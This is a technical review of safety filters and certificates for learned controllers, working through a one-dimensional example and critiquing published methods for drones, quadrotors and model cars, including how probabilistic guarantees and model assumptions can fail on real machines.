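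Suppose x starts at 0.6 again, with u = −1 and a new d drawn uniformly at each step. If V(x) = e^(10x), the expected value of V falls by at least 0.9% a step at every state between −1 and 0.9. For x to get from 0.6 to 0.9, V would have to rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, which has a probability of at most 5%. Otherwise the state reaches the target, so the probability of success is at least 95%. With V(x) = e^(100x), the same argument puts the probability of failure below one in ten trillion. If successive disturbances are correlated, as gusts of wind often are, V need not fall on average from every state, and neither bound is guaranteed.

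## What does a safety filter check at each step?

A safety filter checks each control input just before the machine applies it and replaces any input it cannot confirm as safe. The proof concerns only the filter, so engineers can use an unverified task controller.

Wang and colleagues, in their tutorial on safety certificates, describe a common design with three parts. The fallback policy is a controller designed only to keep the machine safe. The monitor checks whether the task controller's proposed input would preserve safety. The intervention rule determines what the machine does when the monitor rejects that input.

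In the one-dimensional example, suppose the task controller always proposes u = −1, the fastest way to the target, and the fallback is u = +1. A controller can guarantee x > −2 forever only if it starts from x ≥ −0.5, so a filter for permanent safety has to keep x at or above −0.5.

### Three filters at work

The simplest filter checks a value function, V(x). When the task is only to stay safe, V(x) is the lowest value of the constraint c along the trajectory from x, when the control keeps that value as high as possible and the disturbance pushes it as low as possible. For c(x) = x + 2, with values limited to the range from −10 to 10 as before, V(x) = c(x) when x ≥ −0.5 and V(x) = −10 when x < −0.5.

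Suppose the state is −0.49 and the controller proposes u = −1. The disturbance could then take the state to −0.5099, where V is negative. The filter therefore rejects the proposal and applies the fallback, which keeps the next state at or above −0.4899. If the state were −0.48, the filter would accept u = −1, because the lowest possible next state is −0.4998.

This filter leaves the task controller alone for as long as possible, then intervenes abruptly. Wang and colleagues warn that this switching can make the control chatter. In the example with no disturbance, the input keeps flipping between −1 and +1 while the state hovers between about −0.495 and −0.475.

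A control-barrier filter changes the proposal only as much as necessary. With h(x) = x + 0.5 and the worst disturbance, the next value of h is

h(x⁺) = 1.01h(x) − 0.01(1 − u)

At each step, the filter picks the permitted input u that minimises (u − u_task)², subject to the barrier condition h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x). At x = −0.49 with a = 0.5, the condition requires u ≥ 0.49, so the filter changes the input from u_task = −1 to 0.49. This minimisation is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and a computer can solve it in real time.

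A small value of a makes the filter intervene early and gently. With a = 1, the filter intervenes at the same states as the value-function filter, but at −0.49 it applies −0.01 instead of +1. Without a disturbance, the state then settles at −0.495 under a steady input of 0.495.

The condition is linear in u here because both h and the dynamics are linear. In discrete time it is usually nonlinear, and the optimisation can then have several local solutions. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), which uses a value network in a barrier condition, avoids this difficulty by testing a batch of candidate inputs in one pass through the network. The filter applies the closest candidate that passes, but it can miss a suitable input that lies between the candidates.

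A predictive filter simulates what could happen after the proposed input. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, in which the filter searches for a sequence of inputs that starts as close as possible to the proposed one. All the predicted reachable sets must meet the constraints, and the last must lie in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely.

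A simpler version follows a fixed fallback after the proposed input instead of searching for a sequence. In the example, the controller u = −clip(10x, −1, 1) keeps the state in [−0.1, 0.1] under every disturbance, so it can be the fallback, with that interval as the terminal set. Suppose the state is −0.25, the proposed input is u = −1, and the filter simulates 50 steps of the fallback. The proposed input could take the state to −0.2675. Under the worst disturbance, 50 steps of the fallback then bring it only to −0.118, which is outside the terminal set, so the filter rejects the proposal. The closest input that passes is about 0.07. The value-function filter would have accepted u = −1, which is safe, but 50 steps are too few for the fallback to reach the terminal set under the worst disturbance.

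The table shows when each filter would start to override u = −1 if the system started at 0 and moved down.

| Filter | Overrides u = −1 when the state is below |
|---|---|
| Value function | −0.480 |
| Barrier, a = 1 | −0.480 |
| Barrier, a = 0.5 | −0.461 |
| Barrier, a = 0.01 | 0.5, so from the start |
| Predictive, 50 steps of fallback | −0.239 |
| Predictive, 400 steps of fallback | −0.473 |

All these filters keep the state at or above −0.5, so it can never reach the target, which lies below −1. The filters are designed to enforce safety permanently, but the task requires it only until the state reaches the target.

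### Why checking one step is enough

Let S be the set of states that the monitor accepts. To prove lasting safety, we must show that every state in S meets the constraint and that, from every state in S, the fallback leads to another state in S, whatever the disturbance.

Suppose the system is in S. If the filter applies the proposal, it has already confirmed that every possible next state is in S. If it applies the fallback, the next state is in S because S is invariant under the fallback. The same argument applies at every later step, so a system that starts in S never leaves it. Clement and colleagues use this argument to prove their filter safe for a model without disturbances.

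The argument fails if the system starts outside S, or if S includes a state from which the fallback cannot keep the system safe. Suppose a learned value function puts the edge of S at −0.52 instead of −0.5. The monitor then accepts the state −0.51, although a constant disturbance d = −0.5 pushes the state down from there even under full upward control. At step 70, the state leaves the set that the monitor accepts, and the fallback cannot bring it back while the disturbance lasts. The state passes −2 at step 504.

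Many filters for complicated robots rely on a fallback without a proof that it keeps the robot in S. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes one for a game between robots with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs. Its training algorithm, *MAGICS* (2024), trains a fallback, an adversary and a critic together, and provably converges locally to an equilibrium. This convergence doesn't guarantee that the fallback keeps the robot safe, because the adversary may have missed a more damaging strategy.

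ISAACS and gameplay filters train a fallback controller against an adversary. At run time, a single simulated contest between the two covers only one sequence of disturbances. To cover every permitted sequence, the filter must surround the simulated path with a reachable set.

A predictive filter uses the previous plan in place of S, just as a drone can fall back on its last certified plan. When the plan runs out, the terminal set's controller takes over, so if the filter found a plan at the start, the system stays safe indefinitely.

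*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a terminal set by simulating the fallback for long enough. The guarantee holds only if the trajectory comes closest to a violation before the simulation ends. In the example, suppose the fallback is u = +1 and the filter simulates 50 steps from x = −0.9. Under a constant d = −0.5, the state falls to −1.16, which is still above −2, so the check passes. But the state passes −2 at step 133. The state was lowest at the end of the simulation, which suggests that the horizon was too short.

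A passed check still proves that the fallback will keep the system safe for the next 50 steps. This flawed filter happens to suit the example's task better than the correct ones, because it lets the state fall to about −1.4, which is low enough to reach the target.

Knoedler and colleagues use the simulation to build a barrier condition, so the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program whose size doesn't depend on the horizon. A predictive filter's computation typically grows with the cube of the horizon. To account for disturbances, they estimate the worst case from samples, but the samples can miss it. They tested the filter on a real quadcopter, treating the model's errors as disturbances.

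### What is pointwise about a filter

A filter's query is pointwise because it concerns only the machine's current state. The proof behind the answer may cover a whole set, since the induction requires S to be invariant, which is a claim about every state in S.

A safety filter can also check a set of predicted states. The filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues predicts a tube of states that starts at the current state and widens as disturbances accumulate. The check therefore covers many disturbances from a single starting state, whereas the certificates of Li and colleagues begin with a ball of starting states.

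*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) uses reach-avoid methods in a safety filter. The largest robust invariant set contains all the states from which the system can stay safe under every disturbance. The paper divides this set into a target set, like the terminal set of a predictive filter, and the states from which the system can safely reach that target. It uses adversarial training to learn a policy for reaching the target. During operation, the filter checks a tube of states around the predicted path, which it computes with second-order cone programs.

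Wang and colleagues use "pointwise" in another sense in their tutorial, to describe certificate conditions that an analyst can check state by state, without following whole trajectories. A barrier certificate's conditions are pointwise in this sense, although the certificate proves safety for a whole set of states.

Engineers can't use a filter to determine, before launch, from which starts the system will complete its task. If S has been computed, they know from which starts the filtered system will stay safe. But in the example, the system starts safely at x = 0, moves down to about −0.5 and never reaches the target. Running the filter at a thousand starts would not reveal this, because each check covers only the next input.

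The filter can also cause a new failure. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* that a barrier filter can enforce its constraint while other state variables grow without bound, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. For example, a filter that only keeps a cart on its track might brake so hard that the pole balanced on the cart falls over. They also cite earlier work on deadlocks, in which the filter and the task controller together stop the machine before it reaches its goal.

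### When the state estimate is wrong

The value-function filter accepts u = −1 at −0.48 by a narrow margin. If the state estimate can be wrong by 0.05, the true state may be −0.53, from which no controller can guarantee permanent safety.

Checking the whole interval [−0.53, −0.43] exposes the problem, but the fallback fails that check too. One solution is to use the results of earlier checks. If each one covered every state the system could have been in, the true state must still be at or above −0.5. The interval then shrinks to [−0.5, −0.43], and the fallback is safe starting from any state in it.

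*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of check on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a 0.8 m rod through a gate. The system has 16 state variables, which a neural network compresses to eight. Three barrier functions of those eight numbers measure the vertical clearance, the lateral clearance and the energy of the swinging load.

The point version of the filter evaluates the barriers at the estimated state. The set version allows for errors of up to 0.05 in each position and velocity and 0.02 in each angle and turning rate. It passes the set of possible states through the network as a zonotope and uses the lowest value of each barrier. A third version evaluates the barriers at the estimated state and subtracts a fixed margin of 0.031 from each.

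The set version got through the gate in all five test scenarios, the fixed-margin version in two and the point version in one. In 135 of 3,324 barrier evaluations (4.1%), which Wu and colleagues call blind spots, the value at the estimated state was positive or zero but the lowest value over the set was negative. The spread in the table is the difference between these two values.

| Barrier | Mean spread | Largest spread | Blind spots |
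|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical clearance | 0.0702 | 0.0943 | 119 |
| Lateral clearance | 0.0171 | 0.0238 | 16 |
| Swing energy | 0.0057 | 0.0089 | 0 |

The set version is always at least as strict as the point version, because the lowest value over a set can never be higher than the value at its centre. A blind spot is therefore not necessarily an error in the point version. The 4.1% measures how often the two versions gave different results, not how often the quadrotor was in danger. The collisions are better evidence, although there were only five simulated runs.

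The fixed margin was also a weak baseline. At 0.031, it was less than half the mean spread for vertical clearance and more than five times the mean spread for swing energy. Separate margins, each equal to the largest spread for its barrier, would have caught all 135 blind spots and exceeded the mean spreads by only 34% to 56%. Wu and colleagues argue that such margins would be too cautious most of the time, but they don't report testing them.

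The set version is fast enough for flight, since a full control step takes 0.92 milliseconds of the 20 available. But it does not yet provide a proof for the quadrotor. The proof requires the network's simplified dynamics to match the real dynamics closely, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained model's errors are too large for the proof to hold with any of the three barriers.

### Filters built on verified value networks

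A neural value function can support the induction if a verifier proves that the fallback never takes the system out of the set the function marks as safe, as Yang and colleagues did. Clement and colleagues replace Yang's gradient-based search for counterexamples with one that uses decision trees to find boxes of states where violations are common. They then draw many counterexamples from each box. An exact solver still provides the final proof.

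The table compares the two searches by run time and by the share of safe states that the verified network covers, again estimated from 100-step simulations.

| Task | State variables | Gradient search | Box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% in 219 s | 97.4% in 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% in 5,793 s | 94.6% in 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | no proof in 150 minutes | 61.6% in 1,729 s |
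| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% in 8,326 s | 45.0% in 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% in 7,955 s | 69.9% in 1,732 s |

The box search was faster on every task. Its certified region was slightly smaller on the cart-pole, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that its regions were larger on every task.

Clement and colleagues then used the racing-car network as a filter. The four state variables are the car's sideways offset, its heading error and the free room on each side. The fallback controller steers towards the middle of the free corridor. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the task controller collided in all five and the fallback alone in four. With the filter, the car never collided, but the filter overrode the task controller 58% of the time on average. A real car with the same filter passed six obstacles on a track the researchers had not used before.

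The fallback's collisions show that the simulation did not meet the proof's assumptions. According to the proof, the fallback alone keeps the car safe if the car starts in the verified set. In the four runs with collisions, the car must therefore have started outside that set or behaved differently from the verified model. In that model, the free space on each side stays constant, but on a track with obstacles it changes as the car moves. The simulation also included a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbances to the measured heading and corridor.

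To compensate for the delay, the filter predicted where the car would be when the new command took effect. If the predicted state was outside the verified set, the car braked, which the proof doesn't cover. Tests of the whole system produced no collisions, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

A filter with a state-value network needs a model during operation to predict where each input would lead. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, remove this need with a Q-network, which takes a state and an input and classifies whether the input is safe there. They prove that whenever the network accepts a pair, the state meets the constraint and the network will also accept some input at the next state. Their verified sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69 on four tasks, while an ordinary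 network of the same depth had a size of zero on all four. The proof still needs a model, and the one they use includes no disturbance.

### Filters that enforce arrival

A filter can also ensure that the system reaches its target, but keeping the state inside the reach-avoid set is not enough to do this. In the example, the stabilising controller holds the state near 0, and the system could safely reach the target from every state it visits. A filter that only checks whether the state is in the reach-avoid set would therefore never intervene, and the system would never arrive.

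The filter therefore needs a deadline. With N steps left, it accepts an input only if the system is still guaranteed to reach the target within N − 1 steps from every possible next state. Otherwise, it applies the fallback, which is now u = −1. When no steps are left, the state must be in the target.

In the example, the system is guaranteed to reach the target within N steps from any state below 0.5 − 1.5/1.01ᴺ. Suppose it starts at x = 0 with 150 steps left, the stabilising controller proposes the inputs, and the disturbance is zero. For the first 38 steps, the filter accepts u = 0 and the state stays at 0. With 112 steps left, the next state must be below 0.0029, but with u = 0 a disturbance could push it to 0.005, so the filter replaces the input. A switching filter applies −1, while one that changes the input as little as possible applies about −0.21. The filter then intervenes whenever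 the remaining time requires it, and the state reaches the target by the deadline under any permitted disturbance. The constraint holds until then because the state cannot jump over the target.

Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, call this liveness filtering. They identify all the inputs at a given state and time that still guarantee the system will reach its target, then offer three ways to choose among them, from abrupt switching to smooth blending with the task controller. Their framework allows for disturbances but treats reaching a target and avoiding unsafe states as separate problems.

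One of their examples shows why the separation matters. A rocket model with six state variables and no disturbance must reach a landing zone within one second. The zone is 40 units wide and extends from the ground to a height of 20. Its definition doesn't limit the rocket's speed or tilt, so a rocket that crosses the zone sideways at high speed counts as having arrived. The arrival condition also allows the rocket to go below ground level on the way. A reach-avoid value function, computed for each remaining time, could include both requirements.

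Six state variables are too many for an ordinary grid, so Borquez and colleagues trained a DeepReach network for about two hours to approximate the value function. They then sampled states to calculate an error bound that holds with high confidence but is not proven for every state.

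## What does a probabilistic certificate promise?

A probabilistic certificate is a statistical guarantee that a controller fails from at most a small share of its starting states. The analyst simulates the controller from randomly drawn starting states and infers an upper limit on the failure rate. This doesn't require bounds on the network's output, and the number of simulations needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

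A probabilistic certificate promises, with confidence 1 − β, that the controller will fail from at most a fraction ε of starting states drawn from a stated distribution. Here β is an upper limit on the chance that a controller with a failure rate above ε passes the test because the sample missed its bad starting states.

Suppose the controller succeeds from all N independently drawn starts. If its true failure rate were above ε, the probability of this would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the analyst needs 0.99ᴺ ≤ 0.001, which takes 688 successful runs.

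### From sampled trajectories to a bound

Scenario optimisation uses samples to choose a number, instead of testing a claim fixed in advance. It finds the best value that is consistent with every sample. To bound how far trajectories stray from a nominal one, for example, the program looks for the smallest Δ that is at least as large as every sampled deviation, which is simply the largest of them. Smith and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of samples:

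N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d)

Here d is the number of unknowns to be chosen, not a disturbance. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.001 and d = 1, the right-hand side is 200 × 7.908, so the formula requires 1,582 samples. For a single unknown, however, 688 samples are enough here too, because the largest sampled deviation is too small only if all N samples miss the top 1% of deviations. The formula also covers several unknowns, provided the constraints are convex.

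Guaranteeing a lower failure rate requires many more extra samples than increasing confidence does. Reducing β from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of samples from 1,582 to 2,964. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 instead raises it from 1,582 to 15,816.

In the one-dimensional example with u = −1, we can draw each start uniformly between −0.55 and −0.45 and each disturbance uniformly from its range. After 50 steps, the largest deviation among 1,582 runs, which serves as the sampled bound, is typically about 0.15, while the worst-case bound is 0.405. The sampled bound is much smaller because random disturbances largely cancel out. A constant disturbance of +0.5 from a start at −0.45 would produce a deviation about 2.7 times the sampled bound.

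Conformal prediction derives a bound by ranking simulated runs by score. The score might be a run's largest deviation or the amount by which it violates a constraint. If a new run comes from the same distribution as 1,000 earlier ones, each of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1/1,001 chance of exceeding all the earlier scores. The analyst doesn't need to know the distribution, but the method gives only a single probability, averaged over random draws of both the earlier runs and the new one.

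### Where the failures may lie

A failure rate of 1% is an average over the starting states, and the chance of failing can differ from one start to another. In the example with u = −1 and a constant d = +0.5, about 0.8% of starts drawn uniformly from [0, 0.504] fail when each run is allowed 1,000 steps, so a certificate with ε = 0.01 would be correct. But the failing starts form one interval at the top of the range, and a machine that always starts at 0.502 fails every time.

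In twelve dimensions, 1% of the volume can be a large region. If the starting states fill a cube, a smaller cube with sides 68% as long takes up only 1% of its volume.

The guarantee no longer holds if the starts come from another distribution, unless the analyst can bound the difference. If the new distribution is nowhere more than k times as dense as the old one, the failure rate is at most kε. Suppose the analyst sampled starts uniformly from the whole region and certified a failure rate of at most ε = 0.01. If the machine instead starts uniformly within one tenth of the region, the failure rate is at most 10%. If it starts uniformly within one hundredth, the bound rises to 100%, so every start could fail.

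Assuming a probability distribution for the disturbance changes the claim further. Thousands of runs with random disturbances would support a certificate for the state x = 0.6 with u = −1, even though that state is outside the true reach-avoid set.

### A certificate built in stages

Smith and colleagues apply scenario optimisation to the twelve-dimensional drone race. Their model has no separate disturbance, and the rival follows a fixed control law towards the gate. They start from a learned reach-avoid policy and proceed as follows:

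1. The program draws pairs of nearby starts and records the policy's inputs from the first start in each pair. It applies these inputs to both starts and notes the largest distance between the two trajectories at each step. These distances replace the Lipschitz bound of Li and colleagues.
2. It uses the sampled distances to compute a lower bound on the value function. The states where this bound is zero or positive form a coarse global set, which the program computes before the flight.
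3. If the drone is outside the global set during flight, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on that set's boundary and simulates the policy from random starts in the ball. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude the nearest failure and draws new starts. It stops after a round without failures, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
4. If the drone is in neither the global set nor the ball, a fallback controller steers it towards the nearest verified set.

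The fallback, which has no guarantee, is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It simulates many random variations of an initial plan from the learned policy and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. A second MPPI controller, also without a guarantee, takes over once the drone is in the target set, because the learned policy doesn't try to stay there.

Smith and colleagues set ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001 and drew 158 samples for each certificate. The formula gives 158.2, which rounds up to 159, but the missing sample is harmless because 66 are enough for one unknown. The 10% failure rate matters more because it is high for a machine that can crash. They chose it to certify larger sets with fewer samples.

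The local ball is also less informative than a single simulation from the drone's exact state. The model contains no randomness, so that simulation would show whether the policy succeeds from there. The ball helps if the measured state may be wrong, but even then the policy may fail from up to a tenth of the states in it.

In simulation, the full method had the highest success rate in two comparisons, each from 500 random starts. The first was against MPPI with a barrier-function filter, MPPI with penalties for unsafe states, and a reinforcement-learning policy with a barrier-function filter. According to Smith and colleagues, these rivals tended to pursue the goal at the expense of safety. The second comparison was against parts of the method itself:

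- the switching scheme with MPPI in place of the learned policy;
- MPPI alone, without safety constraints;
- MPPI with the learned policy's plan as its starting point;
- the learned policy alone.

The paper plots the success rates but doesn't state the numbers. With 500 starts, each rate has a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The comparisons support the combined controller but don't test the certificates, because the starts came from a bounded region not limited to the verified sets.

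### Does the bound hold for the whole flight?

Smith and colleagues fit the deviation bound separately at each step. With high confidence, at most 10% of pairs exceed the bound at any one step. The global certificate requires the same trajectory to stay within the bound at every step until it arrives. If different pairs exceed the bound at different steps, the failure rates add up. After ten steps the total could reach 100%, and Li and colleagues used 15 steps for this race. The published proof applies the single-step rate to the whole horizon without accounting for this accumulation.

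The actual rate is probably much closer to 10% than to 100%, since trajectories that are unusually far apart at one step tend to be far apart at the next. The analyst can also prove a limit on the failure rate for the whole trajectory by treating the deviation bounds for all 15 steps as one problem with 15 unknowns. The solution is the same list of largest deviations, but the formula requires 439 samples to prove a limit of 10%. With 158 samples, the limit is about 28%. Alternatively, the analyst can fix in advance how the deviation bound grows over time and use the samples to choose a single scale factor. That problem has one unknown, so 159 samples suffice for the whole trajectory.

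The theorem about the global set bounds the probability that a start drawn from the whole sampled region is both certified and bad. An operator needs the probability that a certified start is bad, which can be much higher. If the certified set fills a fifth of the region, a 10% bound allows half of the certified starts to be bad. If it fills a tenth or less, all of them could be bad. Smith and colleagues describe the 10% as a bound on the failure probability for each state in the global set, but the theorem doesn't support that. Drawing the test samples from the certified set would solve the problem.

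The local balls are harder to certify because the program constructs and verifies them in the same procedure. Smith and colleagues derive the guarantee for the final ball directly from the sample formula, which is justified if the ball passed its last round. Each round uses new starting states, so a ball with a failure rate above 10% passes a round of 158 with a probability below 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6 in 100 million. The total risk would be far below β even after a thousand rounds.

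The weak point is the limit on the number of rounds. If the last permitted round finds a failure, the program shrinks the ball and returns it without retesting. In twelve dimensions, reducing the radius by 10% removes 72% of the volume, so only about 45 of the 158 starts would remain inside. Those 45 succeeded, but the program chose the new radius to exclude the failures. The program would avoid this weakness if it returned a ball only after a round without failures.

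Even then, the certificates wouldn't cover the switching controller. The local test assumes that the learned policy flies the drone all the way to the target, and the global test assumes a recorded list of its inputs. But in flight, the program chooses a controller again at every step. If the drone leaves the verified sets, the fallback takes over and the certified trajectory no longer applies.

### What is random, and what is guaranteed

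Two other methods differ in what they guarantee only probabilistically. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) certifies a learned reach-avoid set for a robot that must always be able to retreat to a safe area. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) certifies a network that steers a car along a planned path.

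| Method | What is random | Disturbance | Guarantee | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, local ball after a clean round | the start | none | the policy succeeds from at least 90% of the ball | 99.9% |
| Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, current map | the start | worst case | recorded inputs succeed from at least 95% of the set | 99.9999% |
| Xu and colleagues | the start and every disturbance | random | a new run succeeds with 99.9% probability | not separate |

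Muenprasitivej and Aksaray train a Fourier neural operator, a network that takes one function as input and returns another. It turns a map of obstacles into a value function for the robot's position and heading. When the robot discovers an obstacle, the program computes and certifies a new value function.

To test a candidate set, the program draws starting states uniformly from it and simulates the robot from each one without a disturbance. It then adds a margin equal to the farthest that any permitted disturbance could push the robot off that path, which is 0.55 m after eight seconds in the experiments. A start counts as a success only if the robot still reaches the safe area and avoids the obstacles with this margin. The test therefore accounts for the worst-case disturbance, as the certificates of Li and colleagues do, and only the start is random.

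A set can pass the test even if some sampled starts fail. If k of N samples fail, the set passes when a true failure rate of ε would produce k or fewer failures with probability at most β. With ε = 0.05 and 7,652 samples, a set can pass with about 267 failures. This lets the program keep a large set with a few bad states, whereas a zero-failure test would reject it.

The program tests 30 candidate sets of different sizes and keeps the largest that passes. Each additional test is another chance for a set to pass by luck, so the program applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides β by the number of tests. All the conclusions then hold simultaneously with the original confidence.

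On 20 random maps, the certified sets covered 77% to 78% of the reach-avoid set that a numerical solver computed, and lay entirely inside it. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray attribute this containment to their theorem, but the theorem allows 5% of each certified set to lie outside the reach-avoid set. Computing and certifying a set took 0.33 seconds on the coarsest grid, compared with 0.97 for the solver, and 3.1 seconds on the finest, compared with 26.

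If no candidate passes on the current map, the robot uses a smaller set based on a threshold the program certified in advance. With that threshold, the failure rate is at most 0.5% over random maps and starts. In a check on 4,000 maps with random disturbances, the robot failed twice, both times by missing a deadline, and never collided.

But the 0.5% is an average over maps, and the robot needs the smaller set only on maps where the ordinary test has failed. In planning experiments with disturbances, the ordinary test failed in six of 2,367 certifications, or 0.25%. The average failure rate could therefore be 0.5% even if every one of those cases were a failure.

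Xu and colleagues also treat the disturbances as random. Before training, they compute backward reachable sets around a planned path. From any state in one of these sets, some input takes the car into the next set under every permitted disturbance. They train the network to steer towards the centre of the next set. They then run it from random starts and score each run by adding up the car's distances from a sequence of safe boxes and, at the last step, from the target. A score of zero means the car stayed in every box and ended in the target.

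The score covers a whole run, so the guarantee applies to all steps together and avoids the problem with separate bounds at each step. In each of three tests, all 1,000 runs scored zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new run will also succeed, with 99.9% confidence. They drew the disturbances independently at each step, from a range three times as wide as the stated bound. The wider range makes the test harder, but successful runs with independent draws are still weak evidence of how the controller would handle a disturbance that always pushes the same way.

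The 99.9% also doesn't mean that the network's failure rate is known to be below 0.1%. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 1,000 runs that might have occurred. Some of those sets include failures, and for them the bound on the score could be above zero. A network that fails in 0.2% of runs has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. After 1,000 successes, an analyst can be 99.9% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.69%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 6,905 runs without a failure.

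The backward reachable sets provide a separate, worst-case guarantee that the first set E lies inside the true reach-avoid set R. Only the claim about the network, E ⊆ R(π), is statistical. Xu and colleagues also enlarged the starting set by 10%, 20% and 30%, and the network again succeeded in all 1,000 runs for each enlarged set. The backward sets provide no guarantee for the added states, so the evidence for those states is only statistical.

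## When does a certificate hold on the physical system?

A certificate is a theorem about a model, so it covers a real machine only if the machine behaves as the model allows. A worst-case certificate can depend on six assumptions:

- The disturbance stays within its bound.
- The equations of motion are right.
- The Lipschitz constants are true upper bounds.
- The controller knows the exact state.
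- Nothing important happens between time steps.
- The computers involved calculate exactly.

The proof doesn't establish any of these. Li and colleagues, for example, take the model, the disturbance bound and the Lipschitz constants as given.

### Larger disturbances and wrong models

In the one-dimensional example with disturbances up to D, full downward control can only just hold the state at x = 1 − D against the worst disturbance, so the true reach-avoid set is (−2, 1 − D). If disturbances reach 0.6 instead of 0.5, the set shrinks from (−2, 0.5) to (−2, 0.4), and any certificate for a starting state from 0.4 up to 0.5 becomes false. From 0.45, for instance, a constant disturbance of 0.6 pushes the state upward at every step, whatever the controller does.

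Small errors in the model can do the same damage.

| Difference from the model | True reach-avoid set |
|---|---|
| none | (−2, 0.5) |
| disturbances reach 0.6 | (−2, 0.4) |
| the actuator delivers 90% of the commanded input | (−2, 0.4) |
| the state drifts by 1.25% a step instead of 1% | (−2, 0.4) |
| all three together | (−2, 0.24) |

Some certificates still hold when the bound D is increased. For starts between −0.55 and −0.45 and the input u = −1, the Lipschitz calculation found eight steps at which every trajectory is safely in the target. With D = 0.6, only step 51 is left, and the check fails once D exceeds about 0.618. An analyst can find this limit by repeating the check with larger values of D, and it is worth reporting with the certificate.

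A plan can also fail while the claim E ⊆ R stays true. With D = 0.6, no recorded list of inputs works from any start above −0.364, although every start up to 0.4 is still in R.

Past data give only limited support for a disturbance bound. Suppose the analyst uses the largest of 1,000 measured disturbances as the bound, and the next run lasts 111 steps. If all the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that at least one disturbance in that run exceeds the bound is 111/1,111, or about 10%. Briefly exceeding the bound need not make the run fail. From a state of 0.45 with u = −1, the disturbance would have to stay at 0.6 for 70 steps to push the state past 0.5.

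The usual remedy for a wrong model is to treat its error as an extra disturbance, which makes the certified set smaller than necessary. If the drift is 1.25% instead of 1%, the missing part acts as a disturbance of 0.25x. Its size is at most 0.25 before arrival, so D = 0.75 covers it. The certified set then ends at 0.25 instead of 0.4, because the analysis allows the extra disturbance to push upward everywhere, while the real drift pushes downward at negative states.

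### Estimated Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can be too low but never too high, because the ratio between any two samples is at most the true constant. The earlier network, which outputs −1 up to x = −0.5 and climbs to +1 at −0.49, has a slope of 200 on the climb, so the Lipschitz constant of the system with this network is 1.01 + 0.01 × 200 = 3.01. The climb takes up 0.4% of the interval from −2 to 0.5. An analyst who compares 100 random states with very close neighbours has a 67% chance of missing the climb and getting an estimate of 1.01. A deviation bound based on 1.01 would be false for trajectories that pass through the climb.

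Multiplying the largest gains of the network's layers is a simple way to get a proven upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. For the stabilising controller this gives 4, but the true constant is 2. Using 4 instead of 2 raises the growth factor in the Lipschitz recursion from 1.03 to 1.05 a step, so over 50 steps the recursion multiplies an initial deviation by 11.5 instead of 4.4. A verifier can prove a tighter bound by splitting the region into pieces, but this takes more computation.

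### When the controller misreads the state

An error in the measured state changes the input of any controller that responds to it. If the stabilising controller measures x + e instead of x, the dynamics near zero become

x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + 0.01(d(t) − 2e(t))

An error of up to 0.05 therefore has the same effect as raising the disturbance bound from 0.5 to 0.6, and [−0.5, 0.5] is no longer invariant. At x = 0.5, a reading of 0.45 makes the controller apply −0.9 instead of −1. With d = +0.5, the state rises to 0.501, and it never returns to the interval if the error and the disturbance persist.

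Li and colleagues' recorded inputs depend only on the first measurement, and the certified ball covers the error in that measurement. But their drones flew under feedback, and some crashed when the sensors failed.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify feedback controllers before deployment, for every estimation error within a bound. Standard Hamilton-Jacobi analysis lets the control respond to the true state. They instead fix the controller and combine it with the sensor and the state estimator into one system, whose only inputs are the disturbance d and the estimation error e. With l(x) positive outside the unsafe states, the value function is

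V(x, t) = min over d and e of the lowest l(x(τ)) for τ from t to T

If V is positive, no permitted combination of disturbances and errors can cause a failure before time T. The method does not prove that the system reaches its goal.

Finding the worst error is the difficult part. For a simple control law or a table of inputs, the program can find it exactly. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN bounds the outputs over all possible estimates of a given state, and the analysis then uses the worst input within those bounds. For the stabilising controller at x = 0.2, with errors up to 0.05, the inputs range from −0.5 to −0.3.

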